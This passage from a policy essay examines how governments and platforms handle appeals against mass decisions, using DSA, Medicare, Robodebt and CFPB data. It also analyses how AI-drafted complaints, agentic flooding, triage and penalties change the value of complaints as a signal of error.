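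1. A platform that removes a post, makes it harder to find or suspends an account must normally send the user a statement of reasons. It gives the rule and facts behind the decision, and explains whether software made it and how to challenge it. All but the smallest platforms also send the statement, without personal data, to a public database.
2. The user can complain to the platform for free for at least six months. Software may help to answer, but qualified staff must supervise the process, and the platform cannot rely on software alone.
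3. The user can also take the dispute to an independent body that a national regulator has certified. This costs her little or nothing, and a platform that loses pays the body's fee. The platform must engage with the process in good faith, but does not have to follow the ruling.

The European Commission's database lists 3.8 billion statements of reasons from 367 platforms over a rolling 180-day period. That is about 21 million decisions a day, so the platforms make as many decisions in about 11 hours as the imaginary agency makes in a year. Software made 43% of the platforms' decisions without human involvement. Not all of the decisions are disputes about speech, since Maynard points out in *EU DSA* that a few marketplaces dominate the totals, with Google Shopping alone removing hundreds of millions of product listings a month.

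According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), users challenged 165 million decisions through platforms' internal complaint systems in the Act's first two years. Platforms reversed 30% of them, or almost 50 million. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* counts 45.3 million decided complaints for the second half of 2025 at the very large platforms and search engines that published outcomes. The companies at least partly reversed their decisions in 39% of these cases. Google Search alone received 17.8 million complaints, so one company's methods can shift the overall figures considerably.

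The 45.3 million complaints and 3.8 billion statements work out to about one complaint for every 84 decisions. This is only a rough guide, because the two counts cover different periods and companies. As with Medicare Advantage, nobody can infer from the reversals how many unchallenged decisions were wrong.

Few disputes reach an independent appeal body. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that these bodies reviewed more than 1,800 cases, or about one for every 64,000 internal complaints that platforms had rejected. Even if the true number were ten times higher, the rate would be only one in 6,400. The bodies are new, and one, Appeals Centre Europe, has called them "Europe's best-kept-secret". Tech Policy Press counts nine in their common network, and DSA Observatory's *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* (2026) finds that the bodies have received complaints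 from all 27 member states.

The independent bodies also depend on platforms for evidence. Between November 2024 and August 2025, Appeals Centre Europe could decide only 29 of 343 eligible disputes about YouTube because the company had supplied no content, according to Dawn's *YouTube, platforms not cooperating enough on EU content disputes*. The centre overturned more than three-quarters of the platforms' decisions in its first 1,500 rulings. But the Stanford Center for Internet and Society notes that the centre did not find all of the overturned decisions incorrect, so the figure overstates how often it examined a post and disagreed with the platform. In its next report, which runs to March 2026, the centre still complains that platforms fail to provide the content in the vast majority of disputes over suspended accounts.

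### What platforms have in common with agencies

Platforms can answer complaints more easily than a government agency. They mostly enforce their own terms, and restoring a post usually costs them almost nothing, whereas each Medicare reversal meant paying a hospital. They also want to keep their users, who can often post somewhere else, while a claimant cannot choose another welfare office. Some of the reversals may therefore be attempts to keep customers happy rather than admissions of error.

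Complaints to platforms can also reveal errors in both directions. Appeals Centre Europe hears disputes about harmful content that a platform left up, as well as about content it removed (*Transparency Report*, 2026). In Prendergast's model, nobody complains when an official wrongly grants a benefit, but a person who is threatened online has good reason to complain when a platform wrongly leaves the threat up.

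Despite these differences, the figures show that an organisation can review enormous numbers of complaints if each review is quick. If a person spent five minutes on each of the 45.3 million complaints, the work would take about 4,200 full-time staff for six months, which the largest companies could afford. Independent review has not grown to match. Independent reviewers must get evidence that the platform already has, and they must spend longer on each case to give a reasoned ruling. A government that copied the system might give people a fast answer from the agency that made the mistake, but little chance of an answer from anyone else.

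### One ruling for many decisions

Appeals grow with the number of decisions, but the number of faulty rules and databases causing the errors doesn't necessarily grow. Suppose one coding mistake caused 40,000 of the agency's 200,000 wrong decisions. At the earlier complaint rate of 2.5%, 1,000 of the people affected would complain. Reviewers could spend a year of one person's time on those complaints, or they could rule on one and have the agency rerun the corrected program for everyone, including the 39,000 who never complained.

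Medicare has only partly tried applying one appeal ruling to similar claims. A patient who rents oxygen equipment generates a claim every month, so a single rental can lead to 12 refusals and 12 appeals a year. If the supplier wins the first appeal, the ruling generally doesn't apply to appeals waiting at another level. GAO found that one first-level contractor applied a successful ruling to related appeals within its own area. In 2016 HHS also let a second-level contractor reopen similar claims for oxygen and diabetes supplies after discussing them with the supplier.

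Wider versions were only proposals at the time. GAO wanted appeal bodies to be able to reopen repeated claims, and HHS asked Congress for power to combine them into one appeal. AAPC reported that a Senate committee backed a bill that would have let the government settle similar appeals together. HHS pointed out that someone would still have to check that each patient had received her oxygen. Class-wide correction works best when the error is entirely in the rule, as with a program that refuses every 65-year-old, and less well when a new decision depends on facts that nobody has recorded.

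Test cases are another way to apply one ruling to many disputes. A court picks one or a few typical cases, and the others wait for the result. Deanna Amato's case had much the same effect on Robodebt, and the senior panel of Australia's new tribunal could do the same for later disputes. But an agency can avoid a ruling by settling the chosen case, as Human Services tried to do with Madeleine Masterton. Test cases also work only if other tribunal members or judges follow the result. Medicare's judges decide each appeal afresh and are not bound by one another's findings, so a hospital that had won on a point might have to argue it again.

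Medicare also tried deciding a random sample of a provider's appeals and applying the result to the rest. By August 2015, only one provider had volunteered, with 405 appeals. A judge would have needed about five months to decide these one by one. The pilot was open only to providers with at least 250 disputed claims, so it could not have helped people with a single grievance.

### Deciding which appeals come first

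Putting urgent cases first does not increase capacity, but it can protect the people whom a delay would hurt most. The hearings office began giving priority to patients' own appeals in July 2013. The average wait for these appeals fell from 244 days for those filed that fiscal year to 66 days for those filed in 2017, while the average for all appeals rose above three years. HHS still puts patients first and decides urgent disputes over prescription drugs within 10 days. This worked because providers filed most of the appeals. If nearly every appellant were a patient, giving patients priority would hardly shorten their wait.

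The office also sorted cases by how much work they needed. Since 2017, senior lawyers have been able to decide appeals that do not require a hearing, which leaves judges more time for the rest. In its 2019 budget request, the office proposed adding "magistrates" who would decide claims worth less than about $1,600 without a hearing, at a cost 43% below that of a judge's team. It also proposed charging some users fees.

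### Suspending rules and charging for errors

When appeals against one kind of decision keep succeeding, the government can stop making that kind of decision while it investigates. Medicare's bar on reviewing short stays was such a suspension, although officials and Congress chose to impose it and no fixed reversal rate triggered it. A legislature could make suspension automatic, for example by requiring an agency to stop using any rule whose decisions are overturned in more than half of appeals.

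The threshold would be reliable only with enough appeals. In the earlier example, people win 30% of appeals against a sound rule and 80% against a faulty one. After 10 appeals, the agency would suspend 97% of faulty rules, but also about 5% of sound ones. After 50 appeals, it would suspend almost every faulty rule and only about one sound rule in 1,000.

More seriously, the reversal rate depends on who appeals. In 2022, a 50% threshold would have suspended traditional Medicare's refusals of certain medical equipment but not its refusals of ambulance transport, even though appeals overturned a far larger share of all ambulance refusals. The agency could also stay below the threshold by conceding strong cases before a ruling, unless concessions counted as reversals. A safer rule would have a high reversal rate trigger an audit of a sample of decisions, and would suspend refusals only if the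 audit confirmed the problem.

Charging the agency for each error would give it a reason to act before anyone forced it to. Mild versions exist. Medicare pays hospitals interest when it collects a supposed overpayment and a judge later rejects the finding. Late rulings added about $17.8 million to these payments between 2010 and 2015, a tiny sum compared with the billions that auditors recovered. Platforms also pay a fee when they lose to an outside dispute body, but at €100 a case, losing all 1,800 reviewed cases would cost the whole industry only €180,000. The Senate committee's bill would have required incentives for Medicare's auditors to be accurate.

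A charge large enough to change an agency's behaviour has to make up for the errors that nobody challenges. If a share s of wrong demands ends in a reversal, and the agency keeps the money from the rest, the charge per reversal must exceed

amount demanded × (1 − s) ÷ s

If people successfully challenge 2.5% of wrong $200 fines, the charge would have to be more than $7,800. If they successfully challenged about a third, as the hospitals' survey suggests for auditors' refusals, $400 would be enough. The charge therefore has to be largest where people complain least, which may make it politically difficult to set high enough. It would also give officials a new reason to approve every doubtful claim, unless the agency also had to pay for wrong approvals, which it would take an audit to find.

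## What changes when AI makes complaining almost free

Appeal bodies have coped with mass decisions partly because most people with a grievance never appeal. Tom Loosemore, a partner at the consultancy Public Digital, argues in Computer Weekly's *Flood warning* that many British public services rely on slow, confusing procedures to control demand by putting off people who are entitled to help. As an experiment, he asked an AI agent whether the council tax band for his house was fair. It answered that the band was higher than all his neighbours' and suggested what to do next. He stopped it there, but he estimates that it could have researched, written and submitted an appeal with one click, at a cost of about 12p.

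Anyone who thinks complaints have always favoured the well organised has reason to welcome AI. A chatbot now gives a wrongly fined driver some of the help that lobbyists gave legislators in the dispute over smog and soot. Others fear that AI will make complaints useless to the people who read them. Prendergast's model works only if complaining takes enough effort to discourage people with no case, and AI removes much of that effort for everyone.

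### Who starts to complain

A simple model in *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026) shows whose behaviour changes. A person has a legal problem worth v to her if she wins. She can hire a lawyer for a price p, represent herself or drop the matter. The lawyer wins with probability π_L, and she wins on her own with a lower probability, π_S. Drafting her own papers takes effort worth d, which AI reduces to (1 − a)d. She represents herself when

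(1 − a)d ÷ π_S ≤ v ≤ (p − (1 − a)d) ÷ (π_L − π_S)

Suppose a person with a complaint can hire a lawyer for $3,000 and win 60% of the time, or represent herself with $600 worth of drafting effort and win 30% of the time. Without AI, she represents herself if the problem is worth between $2,000 and $8,000, drops anything smaller, and hires a lawyer for anything larger. If AI cuts the drafting effort by 90%, she represents herself for problems worth between $200 and $9,800.

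With AI, a $500 grievance that a person would have dropped is now worth pursuing, so an overseer hears about more small errors. But she will also handle a $9,000 problem herself instead of hiring a lawyer, which saves her money but halves her chance of winning. Some grievances that a lawyer would have presented well therefore reach the court in a weaker form.

Agencies could provide the help themselves. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) proposes an AI interface that explains a decision to the claimant and then guides her through an appeal, which would partly make up for not being able to afford a lawyer. The explanation would have to give the agency's real reasons, not a justification designed to discourage her. Agencies can't be assumed to meet this condition, since Australia's Department of Human Services conceded cases to keep rulings against Robodebt private.

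### How free complaints can hide errors

Suppose an agency refuses 10,000 claims, and 1,000 of the refusals are wrong. When complaining takes effort, 20% of wrongly refused claimants complain, and 1% of rightly refused claimants do. When AI removes that effort, these shares rise to 80% and 60%. A review body has time to read 290 complaints and picks them at random.

| | Complaining takes effort | Complaining is free |
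|---|---|---|
| Wrongly refused people who complain | 200 | 800 |
| Rightly refused people who complain | 90 | 5,400 |
| Total complaints | 290 | 6,200 |
| Valid share | 69% | 13% |
| Errors found in 290 complaints | 200 | about 37 |

When complaining is free, four times as many people report a real error, but the reviewers find less than a fifth as many errors. Before anyone complains, the odds that a refusal is wrong are 1 to 9. When complaining takes effort, a wrongly refused person is 20 times as likely to complain as a rightly refused one, so a complaint raises the odds to 20 to 9. When complaining is free, a wrongly refused person is only one and a third times as likely to complain, so a complaint barely raises the odds. The reviewers would find 29 errors by reading 290 refusals at random, without looking at the complaints.

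Longer complaints make this worse. If each one also takes three times as long to read, the reviewers get through 97 and find about 12 errors.

The result depends mainly on how many of the people who were rightly refused complain. If 10% of them complained instead of 60%, the reviewers would find about 136 errors. The reviewers would do as well as before only if 4% or fewer complained, because the share of complaints that are valid holds steady only if valid and invalid complaints grow in the same proportion.

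AI might hold that number down by telling people when they have no case. If it talked nine in ten of the 5,400 out of complaining, the valid share would recover to 60% and the reviewers would find about 173 errors. But someone who can appeal with one click has little to lose by ignoring the advice.

The example also supports the optimists, if the agency has enough staff. Reviewers who could read all 6,200 complaints would correct 800 errors instead of 200. They would also get a fairer picture of where the errors are, if people who used to stay silent now complained as often as everyone else. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether agencies can review complaints as fast as people file them.

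### Evidence of agentic flooding

*Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) reports the broadest search for evidence. It defines agentic flooding as what happens when AI tools cause a surge in the number or complexity of requests to a public service and the surge substantially strains the service. The requests include benefit applications, lawsuits and comments on proposed policies, as well as complaints.

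The researchers asked a language model with web search to name services that might be affected in 13 areas of government in each of 12 countries, which produced 2,288 candidates. After further searches by models and checks by a person, 84 cases in 11 jurisdictions remained. To qualify, a case needed a plausible way for AI to have made requests easier, evidence that demand had changed, and a statement from the public body or a reputable outsider that AI was responsible.

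Officials blamed AI in 58 cases, and only outsiders did in the other 26. Requests became longer or more complex in 76 cases (90%) and more numerous in 50 (60%). In almost all cases, people had a chatbot write the text and then submitted it themselves. Agents that handle the whole process, like Loosemore's, were not yet evident.

The method cannot show how common flooding is or how much of any surge AI caused, and Schmitz and colleagues don't claim that it can. They searched only for positive cases and had yearly figures for just 25 of them. Some of the increases began before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The high share of longer requests may also reflect what officials can notice. AI use is easier to spot in a 40-page letter full of legal citations than in a short online form, so the search probably missed cases.

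The German social courts, which hear disputes over benefits, are one of the more serious examples. Schmitz and colleagues report that some of these courts received 55% more cases in 2025 than the year before and largely attributed the rise to AI-generated claims. Some letters were more than 4,000 pages long. Overall, Schmitz and colleagues describe the effects so far as moderate and think services are unlikely to collapse.

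British councils gave similar accounts in late 2026. In October, Rhondda Cynon Taf council noted an increase in social services complaints that AI had probably written (Lewis, *Social services see increase in complaints written by AI*, 2026). Ceredigion council changed its complaints policy to deal with AI-generated complaints (Wallace, *Ceredigion council issues warning over AI-generated complaints*, 2026). In November, Newport council described a growing "wave" of AI-assisted comments and complaints (Thomas, *AI-assisted emails to council adding to 'volume and complexity' of staff workload*, 2026). TechRadar's *Everyone's got a free lawyer* adds that some people trust their chatbot to write a perfect complaint and forget that it can invent sources or cite irrelevant ones.

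Officials who blame AI for the rise in complaints may be overlooking other causes. The Housing Ombudsman, who handles complaints about social landlords in England, investigated 1,111 complaints in the year to March 2020 and 6,380 in the year to March 2025. According to the BBC's *Social housing complaints soar as watchdog warns of 'simmering anger'*, the ombudsman named repairs as the biggest single driver. The Housing Ombudsman (2026) reported in April that complaints were still rising. Some tenants will have used a chatbot to describe problems, such as damp, that they had already noticed themselves.

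### The American complaint portal

The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) passes complaints about financial companies to the companies and publishes how they respond. It has far better figures than most bodies. The CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026) gives these totals:

| Year | Complaints received |
|---|---|
| 2019 | 352,400 |
| 2021 | 994,000 |
| 2023 | 1,657,600 |
| 2024 | 3,187,900 |
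| 2025 | 6,635,400 |

Complaints to the CFPB had almost tripled before ChatGPT existed, so AI cannot be the whole explanation. In 2025, 88% of complaints concerned credit reporting, the records that lenders use to judge borrowers. According to PYMNTS's *CFPB Revises Complaint Portal After Credit Reporting Surge*, the CFPB issued a statement on 24 June 2026 blaming several overlapping causes, including AI tools, social media influencers and credit-repair firms, which dispute entries on people's records for a fee.

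As in the example with 10,000 refusals, the portal seems to have produced many more corrections but a lower rate of success, although the change is smaller. ProPublica reported that more than half of the 2.3 million credit-reporting complaints in 2024 brought some relief, such as a corrected record. In 2025 the share was 40%, but the number of complaints that the three main credit agencies closed with non-monetary relief rose from 1.3 million to 2.1 million.

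These figures may be unreliable because the CFPB found that companies had been using different definitions of relief. Companies may also have become less willing to correct mistakes. The Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, reports that the relief rate in Alabama fell from 49% to 35% and blames the CFPB's new leadership. A falling success rate can mean that complaints have got worse or that the people answering them are doing a worse job.

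### Whether AI-assisted complaints succeed

The best evidence that AI helps comes from the same portal. Shin, Kim and Shin (2026), in *The adoption and efficacy of large language models*, analysed 1,134,512 complaints from 2015 to 2024. They found that people who would otherwise have done badly were more likely to use AI, so comparing success rates would understate its effect. They therefore used an instrumental variable, a factor that influences whether people use AI but should not otherwise affect the company's answer. They estimate that AI raised the chance of relief by 6.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.9 to 8.9).

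*The adoption and efficacy of large language models* also reports three online experiments with 1,010 Americans. AI could make a complaint more likely to succeed by presenting the same facts better. This removes an unfair disadvantage for someone who has a good case but writes poorly. It is less welcome to an overseer, because it means the people who judge complaints respond to presentation as well as facts. Suppose AI adds seven percentage points to every complaint's chance of success, valid or not. A false complaint with a one in ten chance of reversing a $200 refusal would then be worth an average of $34 instead of $20.

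Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, studied about 2.8 million federal civil cases filed in the United States between 2008 and 2025. The share brought by people without a lawyer rose from 11.3% before ChatGPT's release to 16.9% afterwards. That share had hardly changed from year to year before the release, and then rose by about three percentage points a year.

Cohen-Sasson then scored complaints in two large categories, one of them civil rights, for wording that suggested AI drafting. The flagged complaints cited more law than the others, but 61.1% of them were dismissed, compared with 53.6% of the rest, and they were no more likely to win.

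This comparison doesn't show that AI made anyone's case worse. Flagged complaints came disproportionately from people who appeared to be filing for the first time, and some of them might never have sued without AI. The scoring may also flag people who pasted in a chatbot's text without checking it and miss those who used it more carefully. After allowing for false alarms, the scoring flagged only about 14% of complaints written without a court form, while the average number of cases people brought without a lawyer rose by 55%. Either the scoring misses a lot of AI use or something else also drove the increase.

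There is likewise no evidence that AI has improved claimants' chances in Germany's social courts, according to Schmitz and colleagues. One explanation for the difference is that a credit agency can answer a complaint by changing an entry, whereas a judge has to decide whether the facts support a legal claim. Good presentation probably helps less when the reader has to check the facts behind it.

A complaint can also contain both sound and unsound points. In *The five-minute complaint and the five-day investigation* (2026), Mark Buck, the chief executive of a British financial firm, describes one such complaint from a client, which ranged from investment performance to data protection. Some points needed proper investigation, while others made assumptions that the firm could check quickly. Buck has an interest in receiving fewer complaints, and says he cannot know whether AI wrote this one.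 Still, having to answer ten points to find the two that matter is a real problem for a firm, and for the client if the firm misses those two.

### Making it harder to complain

In 56% of the cases that Schmitz and colleagues collected, governments responded to the surge, often just by issuing guidance on using AI. The table shows how many governments used each stronger response and whom it is most likely to shut out. Some governments used more than one.

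| Response | Cases out of 84 | People it may shut out |
|---|---|---|
| Friction, such as fees, caps, identity barriers and blocked access | 14 | People without spare money, identity documents or help with technology |
| Small redesigns, such as a tool for verifying case numbers | 13 | People whose problem does not fit the new format |
| AI tools, such as software that analyses comments or detects forged certificates | 21 | People whose submissions the software misjudges |

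Friction is the fastest of these to introduce. Australia has considered bringing back fees for freedom-of-information requests, and Japanese authorities blocked some internet addresses from submitting comments on energy policy. Schmitz and colleagues expect such measures to work, but warn that they burden poorer people and those who struggle with technology the most.

A fee of, say, $50 can replace the effort that AI has removed if it deters people with no case and people with a good one still find it worth paying. But a woman who has just lost her benefit may not have $50, however good her case. The agency could exempt people on low incomes, but if all of its claimants have low incomes, the exemption removes the fee. In many places it is also illegal to charge for a welfare application.

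Someone other than the complainant can pay for complaints to be reviewed. Social landlords fund the Housing Ombudsman, which raised their annual fee by a fifth for 2026–27 because complaints kept increasing. It is also considering ways to charge landlords that reward them for handling complaints well. Charging landlords pays for more reviewers without deterring tenants from complaining, but it doesn't increase the share of complaints that are valid.

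Caps on complaints per person would not help in the example, because each of the 6,200 people complains only once. Such caps work against a few people or firms that send thousands. British public bodies can already refuse information requests that exceed a cost limit or are vexatious. According to Local Government Lawyer's *Researchers warn of "agentic flooding" of public services with AI generated communications*, whether a request is vexatious under the regulator's guidance depends on its burden, motive and value, not on how it was produced.

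Identity checks help to enforce caps and expose people who file in someone else's name. The CFPB now requires users to confirm an email address and a mobile number when they create an account, and it plans to check postal addresses. In 2025 companies sent back about 533,000 complaints, 9% of those they received, because they suspected fraud or an unauthorised third party. Identity checks would therefore not stop most complaints, even if the companies were always right. One credit agency accounted for more than 90% of the complaints returned for suspected fraud, which suggests that its own policy explains much of the figure.

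The CFPB has also added a notice telling people to dispute an error with the credit agency before complaining. A lenders' trade group quoted in National Mortgage News' *CFPB warns consumers about filing credit bureau disputes* welcomed this as a way to reduce inappropriate complaints. The National Consumer Law Center objects in *New Actions Targeted at Discouraging People* that the new notices also appear to people complaining about mortgages or debt collection, and make them agree to legally doubtful statements before they can ask for help. Such notices may make a tired person give up without deterring credit-repair firms, which will click through them.

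### Forms and AI triage

A structured form helps an agency handle long complaints as well as large numbers of them. The agency can ask the driver when she sold her car and who bought it, instead of inviting a letter. Her answers take seconds to read, while a letter written by a chatbot could run to many pages. Many people will also find such a form easier to fill in, much as they did when the Federal Trade Commission shortened its own.

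A form is limited because its designers decide in advance what can go wrong. A Robodebt recipient might have entered her fortnightly earnings correctly but found no box for objecting that averaging was unlawful. A short space for other comments would let people report errors that nobody foresaw, but it would also bring back some of the long text. All 13 redesigns in the dataset were small. Larger ones, such as connecting government databases so that people don't have to apply, can take years.

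AI triage sorts complaints so that people first read the ones most likely to be valid. Suppose a model flags 80% of the 800 valid complaints and 5% of the 5,400 invalid ones. It passes on 910 complaints, of which 640 are valid. Reviewers who read 290 of these at random find about 204 errors, slightly more than when complaining took effort. If the model wrongly flags 10% of the invalid complaints instead, they find about 157. Triage therefore has to be very accurate to filter complaints as well as effort did, and even the better model misses 160 valid complaints.

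Sorting is easier when many submissions make the same point. RadicalxChange's *Building the canals before the flood* describes how supporters of a campaign to save a go-kart track used AI to help send a council 3,682 submissions. The operator boasted that staff would need 45 days to read the 345,000 words. A model could in minutes reduce the submissions to a few arguments and a count of supporters. Similar software could group complaints by cause, which would have made it much harder to treat the flaw in Robodebt as a series of individual mistakes.

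If a model that triages complaints ranks polished ones higher, people will use AI to polish theirs, and the ranking will favour whoever has the better tool. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026), a study of AI decisions on bank customers' complaints, uses a test that agencies could copy. It has a model change one fact in a complaint and leave the style alone, including spelling mistakes. One version adds a documented error by the bank, another makes the problem the customer's own fault, and a third multiplies the losses by ten. A good triage system should respond strongly to the first two changes and give the same answer when only the style changes.

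Staff should also read a random sample of the complaints that triage sets aside. In the example, the better model sets aside 5,290 complaints, of which 3% are valid. A sample of 300 would contain about nine valid complaints, enough to show reviewers what kinds of cases the model misses.

### Penalties and cheap checks

Lupia and McCubbins showed that a penalty for lying can make a message credible. But most of the 5,400 rightly refused people in the example are probably not lying. They may have misunderstood the rule or be hoping for a second opinion. A penalty for lying would not apply to them, and one that did would have to apply to every complaint that fails.

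Such a penalty can be small. If a false complaint succeeds one time in ten and is worth $200 when it does, a charge of just over $22 for losing makes it not worth sending. But if valid complaints succeed only half the time, an honest person who complains is as likely as not to owe $22 on top of the $200 she has already lost. She still gains on average by complaining, but if she has no savings, she may not risk it.

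More accurate checking lowers both the penalty needed to discourage false complaints and the risk that an honest person will have to pay it. If reviewers accept 95% of valid complaints and only 1% of false ones, a penalty of just over $2 is enough, and an honest person has a one in 20 chance of paying it. A penalty can therefore make complaints informative again without scaring many poor people away, but only where the agency can reliably tell which complaints are valid.

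Penalties can also apply to firms that complain on other people's behalf. A credit-repair company that sends thousands of complaints has a record that a single driver lacks, and reviewers can check 50 of its cases to see whether the share that are valid is closer to 69% or 13%. Reviewers could then read complaints from careful organisations first and charge careless ones for wasted time. The Netherlands acted more directly after objections to property valuations surged, by stopping intermediaries from collecting fees on certain requests. But a firm or charity worried about its record may turn away people with unusual but valid cases.

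If checking becomes cheap enough, the agency no longer needs complaining to be difficult. Suppose software can compare a driver's claim with a reliable register of car sales for ten cents. Checking all 6,200 complaints would cost $620 and find all 800 errors in them. For $1,000, the agency could check all 10,000 refusals and also find the 200 errors that nobody reported. It would then be doing police-patrol oversight, with no good reason to wait for complaints.

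Complaints remain necessary when the person affected knows something that no register contains, such as wages that her employer never reported. These complaints take longer to check, and AI can make checking them harder. In Brazil, some people have used AI-generated medical certificates to claim disability benefits, and a forged payslip would be no harder to produce. The agency can ask the employer or doctor directly, as unemployment auditors do, but each enquiry takes time, so a claimant with a genuine payslip has to wait behind everyone whose documents look equally convincing.
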